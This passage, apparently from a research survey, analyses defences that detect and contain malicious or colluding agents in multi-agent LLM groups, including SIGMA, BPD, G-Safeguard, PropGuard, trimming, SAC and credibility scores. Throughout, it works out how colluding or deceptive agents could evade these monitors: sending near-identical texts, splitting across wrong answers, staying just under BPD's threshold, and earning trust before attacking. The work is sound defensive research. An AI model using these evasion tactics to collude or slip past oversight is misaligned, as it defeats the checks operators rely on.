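Contradictions between the camps cancel out because each one reduces both sides' totals by the same amount, so only the support inside each camp matters. With four honest agents and three colluding ones, the colluding side wins if $q$, the support between colluding agents, is more than twice $p$, the support between honest ones. Honest agents that reason independently may use different words and receive weak support, say 0.4, while colluding agents can send nearly identical texts and receive 0.9. The honest side then has 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and the colluding side 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so the minority wins. An assessor based on text similarity is especially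 vulnerable to this.

A different problem arises when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose three agents give the right answer and five others each give a different wrong one. Each of the three has two supporters and five opponents, for a total of −3, so the right answer has a combined weight of −9. Each of the five has seven opponents, for a total of −7. If the final step adds up the weights behind each answer, all five wrong answers beat the right one. A plurality vote, in which the most popular answer wins, would choose the right answer by three votes to one.

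Comparing individual agents avoids this error, because −3 is higher than −7. In a group of $n$ agents with unit signs, an agent whose answer has $c$ backers, itself included, has a total of $2c-n-1$. The total rises by two with every extra backer, so the agent with the highest weight always backs the most popular answer. Adding up the totals of an answer's backers gives $c(2c-n-1)$, which penalises a minority answer for having a second or third backer.

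The result also depends on whether the sum includes each agent's edge with itself. The formula does not exclude this edge, and a text always has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. If the program counted these edges, the right answer and each wrong one would have the same total, −6. He and colleagues do not say whether the final model should add up the weights behind each answer or compare single replies, so the outcome may depend on which it does.

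When three agents all disagree with one another, every weight is negative. If the contradictions have strengths of 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C, the totals are −1.7 for A, −1.6 for B and −1.5 for C. Agent C has the highest weight only because the assessor was least sure that the others contradicted it.

### The error-suppression lemma

He and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that signed aggregation reduces errors. They divide each agent's state into a signal $s_i$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$, and combine the states in one step:

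$$h_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\,(s_j + \varepsilon_j)$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ contains the signed edges, scaled so that the absolute values in each row add up to about 1. The lemma states that the expected signal-to-noise ratio is at least as high with the signs as without them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{SNR}_i^{\text{signed}}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{SNR}_i^{\text{unsigned}}]$$

It requires the signs to match the signals, so that $s_i$ and $s_j$ point in similar directions when the agents support each other and in opposing directions when they contradict each other. The noise must also average zero and be only weakly correlated between agents.

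Suppose a signal for C is +1 and a signal for B is −1, and an agent that favours C reads two replies for C and one for B, each with a weight of 1/3. Without signs, the combined signal is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. With signs, the agent subtracts the reply for B, and the signal is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. If the errors in the replies are independent, changing the sign of one does not change the amount of noise, so tripling the signal makes the ratio of signal power to noise power nine times as high.

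Suppose an agent favours B and reads one reply for B and two for C. Without signs, the combined signal is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, which points towards the right answer, C. Adding signs changes it to (−1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1, which points entirely towards the wrong answer, B. The signal-to-noise ratio again rises ninefold, and every condition of the lemma holds. The agent could be an attacker, or an honest agent that made a mistake and would have corrected it without signs.

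Under the lemma, signed aggregation thus strengthens whatever position an agent already has, right or wrong. He and colleagues call the signal "true", but it has to mean each agent's own position. If every signal pointed to the truth, no two could point in opposing directions, and the condition on contradictory edges could never hold.

Colluding agents affect the three assumptions differently:

- **Signs that match the signals.** Colluding agents can meet this condition by supporting one another and openly contradicting everyone else. The signs are then accurate, and the readout follows the larger side. If the agents disguise their contradictions as support, the signs no longer match and the lemma does not apply.
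- **Noise that averages zero.** If the signal means the right answer, a colluding agent's error always points the same way. With the right answer at +1 and the colluding reply at −1, the error is −2 every time, and no amount of repetition averages it away. Treating the wrong position as part of the signal restores the assumption but brings back the problem of the agent that favours B.
- **Weak correlation.** Colluding agents make the same error by design, so averaging several of their replies leaves as much error as a single reply.

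The last assumption is doubtful even for honest agents. Batra and colleagues found that three agents that debate questions they had disagreed on end up worth little more than one independent voter. Language-model agents can make correlated and biased errors, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they present their analysis as qualitative insight, not a guarantee.

The lemma also covers a simpler update than SIGMA's, a single step in which an agent subtracts its opponents' states. SIGMA's update has two states and extended sets, and it runs through prompts. Derr and colleagues warned against treating negative links as the reverse of positive ones, which is what subtraction does.

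A second result, on stability, limits how much the states can grow. If the function that processes them multiplies their size by at most $L$, then so does each round. He and colleagues conclude that the process converges when $L$ is below 1, but their inequality then implies that all the states shrink towards zero. At $L = 0.5$, at most a sixteenth of the original size remains after four rounds. This outcome is stable but useless for choosing an answer, and there is no evidence that a language model reading prompts satisfies such a limit.

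### A theory of networks of critics

In *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Javed (2026) applies Altafini's model to language-model agents that criticise one another. The paper appeared in March, before SIGMA. Each agent's state is the log-odds between two options, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An agent that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a state of about 2.2, and an undecided agent has a state of 0. A positive edge means one agent reinforces another, and a negative edge means one agent criticises another. Edges can run in one direction only.

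Javed assumes that the question has two options, that the randomness in the models' output averages to zero, and that the network does not change. For connected, balanced networks, he proves that the two camps approach opposite values exponentially fast. This follows closely from Altafini's result, and Javed points out that this outcome is a deadlock when the group has to find one answer.

He also gives a quick test for balance. The program labels one agent plus, then gives each neighbour the same label if their edge is positive and the opposite label if it is negative. If an agent needs both labels, the graph is unbalanced. The test is sound for two camps, but it would report a fault in any group where three agents give three different answers.

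Other parts of the theory are less secure. Javed argues that an odd number of criticisms in a loop makes agents revise their answers without end. He writes the effect of agent $j$ on agent $i$ first as

$$|\sigma_{ji}|\,\bigl(x_j - \operatorname{sgn}(\sigma_{ji})\,x_i\bigr)$$

and then uses a matrix that corresponds to Altafini's version,

$$|\sigma_{ji}|\,\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma_{ji})\,x_j - x_i\bigr)$$

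The two expressions give different results when the edge is negative. If both agents are at 1 and the criticism has strength 1, the first expression raises agent $i$'s state at a rate of 2, and the second lowers it at the same rate. For three agents that criticise one another in a loop, the states grow without limit under the first expression, but oscillate and decay to zero under the second. Javed's proofs use the second, which does not support his claim of endless revision. In one of his own examples, which pairs a writer that always agrees with a critic that always objects, the states also decay to zero.

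His main consensus theorem is meant to show how a network with critics can reach one shared answer. It requires a single leading group of agents that can influence all the others, a balanced graph, and camps with unequal total expertise. But in the proof, the two camps end at opposite values, and unequal expertise changes only how far those values are from zero. Under the equation, if all agents share a state of 1, a critic with strength 1 immediately moves its target away at a rate of 2. The agents therefore cannot stay in agreement on any nonzero value if even one of them criticises another.

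Two of Javed's examples remain useful. In one, a lead agent sends messages to three followers but reads none of theirs. All the edges are positive, yet every agent ends up with the lead agent's first opinion, even if it is wrong. In the other, an agent with a hidden prompt cooperates at first and turns hostile later. A balance check before the change finds nothing wrong, because the signs reflect only what the agent has written so far.

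Javed also proposes a repair for deadlocked networks. It divides the network into overlapping groups of three. If two agents that share an edge have equal expertise weights, it slightly changes one of the weights. He reports the following accuracy for five copies of Llama 3 8B on two sets of school mathematics problems.

| System | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 78.1 | 71.2 |
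| Majority vote | 84.5 | 76.8 |
| All agents criticise one another, no repair | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overlapping groups with repair | 92.4 | 86.3 |

The repaired network beat the majority vote by 7.9 and 9.5 points, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Javed probably got the zero scores by counting every debate without agreement as a failure, since some agents would still have held right answers. The repaired network also exchanged messages for 14 rounds on average, while the vote used one. Javed reports no test of the same groups over the same number of rounds with unchanged weights, which would be needed to show that the repair caused the gain.

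## Tracing the final answer back to find bad agents

SIGMA uses signs to decide how much each reply should count. Backward Propagation Detection (BPD; Wu et al., ICML 2026) uses them after the group has answered, to find which agent pushed it towards that answer. BPD scores each agent by how its messages relate to the final answer, flags any agent whose score lies far from the others', and cuts off its messages. It needs neither an answer key nor a detector trained on examples of attacks.

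### Scoring a conversation backwards

BPD first unrolls the conversation into a graph, round by round. An agent that writes in three rounds becomes three nodes, and each message becomes an edge from a node in one round to a node in the next. Messages only go forwards in time, so the graph has no loops and scores can be passed back through it one round at a time.

The flat group described earlier works in three rounds, producing first answers, then comments, then revised answers. When revising, each agent sees its own first answer and the four comments on it. In the hierarchy, two advisors write the comments, and the five respondents then revise their answers.

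The scoring model described earlier gives each edge a sign $g$ of 1, 0 or −1. A last-round node scores +1 if its answer matches the group's final answer and −1 if it does not. The score of each earlier node $u$ depends on the nodes $v$ that received its message:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{k_u}\sum_v g_{uv}\,S(v)$$

where $k_u$ is the number of receivers. A message earns credit if it agrees with a receiver that has a positive score, or contradicts one that has a negative score. The calculation resembles PageRank, which ranks a web page by the ranks of the pages that link to it.

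An agent's total, $\bar S_i$, is its average score over all the rounds in which it wrote something, including the last. In a group of $n$ agents, BPD flags agent $i$ if its average distance from the others is at least 1.5:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|\bar S_i-\bar S_j\right| \ge 1.5$$

Unusually low and unusually high scores both count as signs of an attacker. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, an earlier version of the work, that the attacker's score should be unusually low if the group rejects its argument and unusually high if the group accepts it. The score should be high in the second case because the honest agents opposed the winning answer before they gave way.

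The formula becomes much simpler when there are only two answers and every sign is correct, with no neutral labels. Suppose a message backs the final answer. The receiver's score and the edge are both +1 if the receiver also backs that answer and both −1 if it opposes it, so their product, the message's score, is +1 either way. By the same reasoning, a message against the final answer always scores −1. An agent's total is then the share of its messages that backed the final answer minus the share that opposed it, whatever the communication graph. Passing scores backwards can change the outcome only if there are more than two answers, or if some labels are neutral or wrong.

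### Which agents the threshold catches

The distances in this table follow from the formulas above and are not results from Wu and colleagues. The calculations use last-round scores, which equal the totals if no agent changes its answer and the signs are correct. All attackers in a group back the same wrong answer.

| Agents | Outcome of the vote | Distance, losing side | Distance, winning side | BPD removes |
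|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 attacker loses to 4 honest agents | 2.0 | 0.5 | The attacker |
| 5 | 2 attackers lose to 3 honest agents | 1.5 | 1.0 | Both attackers |
| 5 | 3 attackers beat 2 honest agents | 1.5 | 1.0 | Both honest agents |
| 7 | 3 attackers lose to 4 honest agents | 1.33 | 1.0 | Nobody |

BPD computes its scores starting from the group's final answer, so it treats the winning side as the reference whether or not that side is correct. When three attackers win, it removes the only agents that were right. When two attackers lose in a group of five, their distance is exactly at the threshold, and a single neutral label on one of their messages could bring it below.

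If $m$ of $n$ agents are on the losing side, each has a distance of

$$\frac{2(n-m)}{n-1}$$

which reaches 1.5 only if $m$ is at most $(n+3)/4$. In a large group, a losing minority of much more than a quarter therefore escapes. Wu and colleagues chose 1.5 because it performed best in their experiments. With five agents whose answers stay fixed, any threshold above 1.0 and up to 1.5 would flag the same agents. A threshold above 1.5 would catch only lone dissenters, while 1.0 or less would flag all five agents after a three-to-two vote. The best value therefore depends on the size of the group, and Wu and colleagues leave thresholds that adapt to future work.

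Detection is harder when agents change their answers. Suppose agents 1 to 4 first choose C in the shop example, agent 5 argues for B, and in a second and final round all five choose B. Agent 5 scores +1 in both rounds, while the others score −1 in the first and +1 in the second. Agent 5's total is therefore 1, the others' totals are 0, and agent 5's distance is only 1.0. BPD flags nobody even though the attack succeeded, because the average includes the last round, in which everyone agrees.

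In the flat group's three rounds, the same attacker has a distance of 1.33 if all four honest agents switch to B in the last round and 0.67 if they switch in the second. The attacker is easier to detect when B wins by a narrower margin. If only two of the four honest agents switch, both in the last round, B wins by three votes to two and the attacker's distance is 1.67.

A single attacker that knows the rule could avoid detection by giving the right answer in the first round and arguing for B afterwards. If nobody follows it, its total is −1/3 and each honest agent's total is 1, a distance of 1.33. In the flat design, giving the right answer first weakens the attack only slightly, because agents that revise their answers see the attacker's comments on their work but not its own first answer.

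Two attackers can also avoid detection by choosing different wrong answers. Suppose three agents answer C throughout, while one attacker answers A and the other answers B. The attackers contradict each other, and because both have negative scores, each contradiction raises the other's score. This is the "enemy's enemy" error from balance theory. Over three rounds, each attacker's total is −0.71, each other agent's total is 0.92, and the attackers' distance is 1.22. BPD would have flagged the attackers if both had chosen B.

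BPD flags honest dissent in the same way as an attack. If five honest agents choose between two options, each is independently right 70 per cent of the time, and none changes its answer, they all agree in only 17 per cent of conversations. BPD would flag at least one of them in the other 83 per cent. Agents usually move towards agreement during discussion, so the actual rate of false alarms should be lower. Measuring accuracy without an attack would miss many of these false alarms, because removing agents that lost the vote does not change the winning answer.

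### A classifier trained on known attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, train a classifier to recognise attackers from their messages. They simulate conversations with known attackers, turn the text into embeddings, and represent agents as nodes and their exchanges as edges. The classifier, a graph neural network, combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours and messages to estimate the probability that the agent is an attacker. After every round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing edges of agents classified as risky.

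G-Safeguard can intervene while the agents are still talking, whereas BPD needs the final answer before it can score any agent. Winning the vote does not automatically protect an attacker from G-Safeguard, because its classifier does not use the group's answer. But the classifier has to learn to recognise attacks from examples, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may already have accepted the error by the time it identifies the attacker.

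Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on conversations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and also tested it with four other models. They define the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave wrongly. For DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star network, the rate on MMLU questions after three rounds was 45.8 per cent without the defence and 7.3 per cent with it. The defence sometimes failed to transfer to other models. When attackers used compromised tools against groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, the defence raised the attack success rate in all four types of network, for example from 16.7 to 25.0 per cent in the star.

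Wang and colleagues trained such a classifier on groups of eight agents and applied it unchanged to groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 50.8 to 11.5 per cent, and with 80 agents from 22.8 to 2.2 per cent. These results are evidence against Wu and colleagues' argument that such a classifier needs retraining for new graph structures.

Developers of competing defences have also found that G-Safeguard works. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MMLU questions in randomly connected groups, where it cut the attack success rate from 41.0 to 17.5 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 58.3 to 22.7 per cent with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. In the *PropGuard* tests, the rate fell from 42.3 to 17.7 per cent for a tree-shaped group on MMLU, but only from 24.7 to 23.0 per cent for a chain on mathematics problems.

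Neither of these studies includes BPD in its main comparison. The published evidence for BPD appears to come only from its developers.

### BPD and G-Safeguard on the same tests

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in flat and hierarchical groups on 100 MMLU questions in each of five subjects: algebra, mathematics, chemistry, computer science and security. In the default attack, a manipulated agent chooses a wrong answer and argues for it, as in the experiments of Amayuelas and colleagues. Wu and colleagues do not state the number of attackers, but the code that accompanies the paper (Wu, 2026, *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (BPD)*) attacks one respondent by default.

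With GPT-4o in the flat group, accuracy was 88.4 per cent without an attack and 76.3 per cent with one. BPD raised it to 85.4 per cent, recovering three-quarters of the loss, and G-Safeguard raised it to 83.7 per cent. The 1.7-point difference between the two defences is eight or nine questions out of 500, which could be due to chance.

BPD identified the attacker in 91 per cent of cases in the flat group and 93 per cent in the hierarchy, compared with 87 and 89 per cent for G-Safeguard. When BPD missed the attacker, it tended to flag the agents most affected by the attack, so cutting off their messages still helped. These rates do not include conversations without an attacker, where any accusation would be false.

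The results with DeepSeek-V3 were similar. In the flat group, the attack lowered accuracy from 90 to 78 per cent. BPD raised it to 88 per cent and G-Safeguard to 85 per cent. BPD identified the attacker in 91 per cent of cases in the flat group and 95 per cent in the hierarchy.

BPD also worked on free-text tasks. Wu and colleagues gave the groups general questions, medical questions and conversations to summarise, and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5. Under attack, the average rating for GPT-4o in the flat group fell from 4.94 to 4.34 without a defence, but was 4.92 with BPD and 4.80 with G-Safeguard. On these tasks, however, deciding whether an agent's last reply matches the final answer takes judgement, and every score in the graph depends on that decision.

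Wu and colleagues then varied the attack. The attacker could:

- argue for a wrong answer, as before (harmful);
- choose a poor option while avoiding the best one (suboptimal);
- misinterpret the question (reframing);
- claim that a harmless question is dangerous, so that the others refuse to answer (trigger);
- copy another agent's reply with a small change that alters its meaning (modification).

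They repeated these tests in a network where the links between agents, the attacked agents and the type of attack changed during the experiment. The table shows the accuracy of the flat group.

| Attack | Fixed network, no defence (%) | BPD (%) | G-Safeguard (%) | Changing network, no defence (%) | BPD (%) | G-Safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 79 | 88 | 85 | 76 | 87 | 81 |
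| Suboptimal | 77 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 83 | 81 |
| Reframing | 82 | 88 | 86 | 77 | 90 | 82 |
| Trigger | 77 | 89 | 85 | 76 | 87 | 83 |
| Modification | 74 | 90 | 81 | 72 | 90 | 79 |

BPD's lead is largest against the modification attack, which exploits the weakness of embeddings described earlier. In the fixed hierarchy, BPD raised accuracy under this attack from 76 to 86 per cent, while G-Safeguard raised it to 80 per cent.

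Changing the network made little difference to BPD, which identified 92 per cent of attackers in the flat group in both settings. G-Safeguard's rate fell from 87 to 84 per cent in the flat group and from 88 to 83 per cent in the hierarchy. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that BPD adapts better to changing networks, but G-Safeguard still identified more than 80 per cent of attackers without retraining.

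BPD's lead over G-Safeguard in the main results needs cautious reading, because BPD's own detection rate differs by as much between two sets of results. In the flat group, it is 91 per cent in the main results but 87 per cent in the comparison of attacks, although the harmful attack in that comparison is the same as the default attack. Different test questions may explain the gap. BPD still came out ahead in most of the comparisons.

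To measure how much the backward pass contributes, Wu and colleagues removed it and named the agent with the lowest average score as the attacker. The detection rate fell from 92 to 86 per cent in the flat group and from 93 to 85 per cent in the hierarchy, and accuracy fell by two to three points. But choosing the lowest score also stops the method from detecting an attacker whose score is unusually high because its attack succeeded, so removing the backward pass may not account for all of the loss.

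BPD adds little time. On mathematics questions with three rounds, it increased the time from 1.89 to 2.03 minutes for five agents and from 4.39 to 4.74 minutes for ten. With five rounds, it added 5 to 7 per cent. These figures cannot include a second run of most conversations, which would roughly double the time.

Wu and colleagues tested attackers that had been told how the scoring works. This is a weaker test than one in which the attacker aims for a distance just under 1.5, for instance by giving the right answer in the first round. They also treat cases with more attackers than the Byzantine threshold as out of scope. In classical distributed computing, this threshold is just under a third of the participants, so it allows one attacker in a group of five and two in a group of seven.

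BPD can still miss attackers within that limit. A single attacker that converts every other agent is within it, and so are five colluding attackers in a group of 16. If those five lose the vote, each has a distance of 22/15, or about 1.47, and BPD flags none of them. The experiments do not state the number of attackers, so they give no evidence on how well BPD handles collusion.

### What happens after an agent is flagged

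Cutting off an attacker's messages does not undo their effect on agents that have already changed their answers. Zhou and colleagues call these agents infected. They let attackers spread an error in one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers and one that also dealt with the infected agents. When the infected agents remained, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 per cent higher for attacks through an agent's memory and 30 per cent higher for attacks through its tools.

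INFA-Guard trains a classifier to distinguish attackers from infected agents, which have picked up an error from another agent. It treats an apparently infected agent with no suspicious neighbour as a probable false alarm, because the error must have come from somewhere. INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent it considers honest, and has a language model correct the infected agents' replies. On general-knowledge questions with Qwen3-235B-A22B, the attack success rate was 79.3 per cent without a defence, 26.3 per cent with G-Safeguard and 13.4 per cent with INFA-Guard. Replacing attackers with copies keeps the network intact, but the copies may repeat each other's mistakes.

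*PropGuard* repairs the conversation after finding the source of the harm. Like BPD, it unrolls the exchange by round, but it looks for harmful content instead of starting from the final answer. A small graph network estimates how risky each reply is. A trained inspector agent starts from the riskiest replies and follows the links between messages to find where the error may have spread. A further check identifies which of these replies are harmful, and PropGuard treats any that received no harmful message as sources. It corrects each source, for instance by cleaning the agent's memory or generating a new reply, and reruns only the later steps that depended on it. This keeps the useful messages that cutting an agent off would lose. On MMLU, with the agents arranged in a tree, it reduced the attack success rate to 12.0 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for G-Safeguard.

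According to Wu, BPD's published code reruns the question with the flagged agent's outgoing edges cleared and also switches the agent to "benign mode". An experimenter can make this switch because the attack is only a prompt, but an operator cannot make a real attacker honest. If the reported results come from this procedure, they may overstate how much cutting the agent's messages would achieve on its own.

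In the earlier vote calculation, with four honest agents and one that is always wrong, the majority is right 65.2 per cent of the time. Removing the bad agent and breaking ties at random raises this to 78.4 per cent, while turning it into a fifth honest agent raises it to 83.7 per cent.

Other methods differ mainly in how they choose which agents to remove. *GUARDIAN* trains a network to compress and reconstruct the conversation graph, and treats the parts it reconstructs badly as suspicious. This requires no labelled attacks, but it may also flag an unusual reply that is original and correct. Feng and Pan train a model to give each agent a credit score relative to the others, and repeatedly remove the lowest-ranked agents. If such a rule always removes two agents, it will remove at least one honest agent when there is only one attacker.

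## Defences that use trimming, track records or checking

SIGMA and BPD use the relations between the agents' replies. Other defences trim replies on the assumption that the number of bad agents is limited, weight agents by their record on earlier questions, or check the content of a reply. Defences that use records or checks can favour a reply that every other agent contradicts, which a count of agreements can't do, but they also need resources such as labelled past answers, a reliable judge or a trained verifier.

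### The one-third limit

In the early 1980s, computer scientists worked out how many Byzantine participants a group can contain and still be certain of agreeing. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the result for $N$ agents, of which $B$ are Byzantine. A procedure that guarantees exact agreement exists if and only if

$$N \ge 3B+1$$

A group needs at least four agents to tolerate one bad agent, and at least seven to tolerate two. This result assumes that every agent can send messages directly to every other, that messages arrive reliably in synchronised rounds, and that the receiver knows who sent each one. The procedure needs at least $B+1$ rounds, where $B$ is the number of bad agents.

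A bad agent can send different messages to different neighbours. Suppose agent 1 tells agent 3 that its answer is C, but agent 2 tells agent 3 that agent 1 said B. Agent 3 cannot tell whether agent 1 gave two answers or agent 2 is lying. This problem disappears if a trusted program collects one reply from each agent and counts the votes. Honest agents that all give the same answer then win whenever they are more than half of the group.

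If each agent hears only from its neighbours, guaranteed agreement also requires $B < \kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest number of agents whose removal can split the network. A star has $\kappa = 1$ and a ring has $\kappa = 2$, so neither can tolerate even one Byzantine agent, however many honest agents it contains.

These guarantees are about agreement among the honest agents and don't ensure that the answer is correct. If all the honest agents start with the same wrong answer, a procedure that works as intended will preserve it.

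### Trimming extreme values

When agents have to agree on a number, each can sort the values it receives, discard the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest, and average the rest. Suppose four honest agents give estimates of 94, 95, 97 and 98, and an attacker gives 500. The plain average is 176.8, but trimming with $B = 1$ removes 94 and 500 and leaves an average of 96.7.

The attacker would have had the same effect by giving 98. Trimming removes any value above all the honest ones, because it is among the $B$ highest, and likewise removes any value below them all. The remaining values therefore lie between the lowest and highest honest values. However, trimming also discards honest values, here 94.

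The attacker could instead send 500 to some agents and 0 to others. Those that receive 0 discard 0 and 98, and the remaining values average 95.3. The honest agents' values started up to 4 apart and are now at most 1.3 apart, and further rounds bring them closer.

Trimming fails with only three agents. Suppose the two honest agents hold 94 and 98, and the attacker sends 0 to the first and 500 to the second. After trimming, each honest agent is left with only its own value. The attacker can repeat this in every round, so the honest agents stay at 94 and 98.

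Trimming can also split a sparse network in two. Suppose there are two clusters of four agents, and each agent hears the other three in its cluster and one in the other cluster. All agents in one cluster hold the value 90, and all agents in the other hold 100. If each agent trims one value from each end, it discards the only value from outside its cluster, so the clusters stay at 90 and 100 even with no attacker. The general condition prevents such splits by requiring that, however the network is divided, some agent hears more agents outside its part than trimming can remove.

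Anand and Pappas tested trimming with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, which had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In the fully connected group, the classical limit allows up to seven attackers. Without trimming, the models often failed well inside that limit. In ten trials for each setting, they agreed 70 per cent of the time with no attackers, 10 per cent with two and 30 per cent with four. The classical theorem establishes that a suitable procedure exists, but prompting a model to move towards the others is evidently not enough. With trimming, the models agreed every time with two and with four attackers.

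Trimming kept working beyond seven attackers because these attackers pushed towards the ends of the range and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker that proposed values inside the honest range could evade the filter. In a separate test on a sparser but still dense network, the agents usually agreed even without trimming, which added little.

The operator does not need to know the exact number of attackers. When Anand and Pappas removed six values from each end even though there were no attackers, agreement rose from 60 to 100 per cent. But this left each agent with only two or three numbers from the middle of the range, and these were nearly the same for every agent, so agreement was easy. The task had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether trimming helps a group find one.

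### From numbers to text

Trimming works on numbers because they have an order, which lets a program find the extremes, and because a value between two honest values is a sensible compromise. Multiple-choice answers have neither property. If two agents choose A and two choose C, B is not a compromise between them. Written plans have no highest or lowest either, and joining half of one plan to half of another may produce something worse than both.

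An attacker's influence is also harder to limit when agents exchange text. A number inside the honest range can shift an average only slightly, but one persuasive paragraph can change an agent's whole answer. Removing the replies with the most unusual embeddings does not restore that limit. In the tests on climate claims described earlier, honest replies varied widely, and attacks that gave the usual verdict for bad reasons did not stand out.

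Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), uses scores to supply the missing order. Each agent's model rates its own reply and every neighbour's reply from 0 to 1 for correctness. The agent discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring replies among those rated below its own, then reads the remaining replies with their scores and writes a new reply. In the shop example, agent 1 might give its own answer 0.9, agents 2 and 3 scores of 0.95 and 0.9, and agents 4 and 5 scores of 0.3 and 0.2. With $F = 1$, agent 1 discards agent 5's reply but still reads agent 4's argument for B.

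The design assumes that no agent has more than $F$ Byzantine (faulty or hostile) neighbours. It also requires the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group. The two clusters of four fail this test for $F = 1$, because each agent has only one neighbour outside its cluster and the test requires an agent with at least two.

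Under these conditions, a reliable agent never keeps a reply that scores lower than every reliable agent's reply. The guarantee concerns only scores, so a wrong argument that scores 0.9 survives even if a right one scores 0.6. This may be how the trained insider in experiments by Ju and colleagues got past the filter. The guarantee can also fail for a weak agent that gives its own answer a low score, because the filter removes only replies that score even lower. Lee and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which an overconfident agent discards the replies that would have corrected it.

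SAC did well against the attack it was tested against. One test used a 500-problem mathematics benchmark and a fully connected group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The strong agents' scores rose from 68 to 72 per cent, and the weak agents' from 42 to 55. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, however, the strong agents lost between 5 and 10 points, depending on the network.

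The earlier test with three adversaries and four strong agents shows why such comparisons should include a plain vote. The four strong agents were all correct from the start, so a vote before any discussion would have been right every time. Six rounds of SAC lowered accuracy to 93.3 per cent. SAC is meant for networks without a trusted vote counter, but in this test a network that had one would have done better to vote at once. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, SAC also makes $n(1+2T)$ model calls, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven for the vote.

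In Ju and colleagues' number game, SAC lowered the rate of agreement when nobody was attacking, whereas Anand and Pappas's sorting rule raised it. The games and models differed, but when the answers are numbers, sorting them takes less computation than asking a model to judge them, and avoids relying on a judge that could be misled.

### Credibility from past answers

A group that answers many questions can learn which of its members to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a starting score of, say, 0.5. After question $t$, they update agent $i$'s score $c_i$ by

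$$c_{i,t} = c_{i,t-1}\,(1+\eta\, k_{i,t}\, r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward from −1 to 1 for the quality of the group's answer, $k_{i,t}$ is the agent's contribution to that answer, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The scores then weight the agents' replies to the next question. One version takes the weighted average of the replies' embeddings and returns the reply nearest to it. Another gives the replies and scores to a trusted coordinating model.

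Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2, every agent starts with a score of 0.5, and the group gets a question entirely wrong, for a reward of −1. The score of an attacker with a contribution of 0.5 drops to 0.45, while that of an honest agent with a contribution of 0.1 drops to 0.49. After ten such questions, their scores are 0.17 and 0.41.

If the agents do not communicate, an agent's contribution can be its Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in reward when the agent joins the group, taken over all possible joining orders. If the agents do communicate, removing one would change the others' replies, so a language-model judge reads the transcript and estimates each agent's contribution.

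Applied as written, the Shapley version can move scores in the wrong direction. Suppose one honest agent and two attackers decide by vote. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or no answer. The honest agent's Shapley value is then 2/3 and each attacker's is −5/6. Because the group answers wrongly, the update multiplies these values by −1, which lowers the honest agent's score and raises the attackers'. In the reported runs the attackers' scores fall, so the program probably rescales the contributions.

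The main experiments used five agents, three of them prompted to introduce subtle errors. The agents were copies of one of three small open models, and the stronger GPT-4o mini was the judge. When Llama 3.2 agents spoke in a chain, showing the coordinator the credibility scores raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 20 points, to 43.0 per cent. With Qwen2.5 agents linked at random, accuracy rose by 10.5 points, to 75.5 per cent. In one reported setting, with Mistral agents answering research questions in a chain, using the scores lowered the result by 7 points.

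On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, the coordinator with scores stayed within two points of 31 per cent accuracy as the number of adversaries rose from one to four out of five agents. The coordinator without scores never exceeded 24 per cent. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the first result as stability, but each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

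On grade-school mathematics, a simple majority vote beat credibility scoring even though most agents were adversarial. This was possible partly because the adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer during the exchange, which also makes the experiment a mild test of a defence against hostile majorities.

The method cannot learn without feedback. If the reward is always zero, every credibility score stays at its starting value and the agents keep equal weights. Inaccurate feedback is worse than none. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 54 per cent. On 50 programming tasks, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the group with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 per cent, while a single agent had solved 32 per cent before any communication. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that if a stronger judge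 is available, it may be better to give that judge the task directly.

They did not test an agent that behaves well before attacking, but its score can be predicted from the update rule. With $\eta$ at 0.2 and a contribution of 0.2 to each right answer, an agent climbs from 0.5 to the maximum of 1 in 18 questions. If it then causes wrong answers with a contribution of 0.5 each, its score is still 0.53 after six of them. An attacker interested in only one question would do its damage before its score fell. In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, an attacker that earned trust on warm-up questions then succeeded far more often than it had without trust scores, which suggests that this kind of attack is a real danger.

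### Confidence, and six "malicious" agents out of seven

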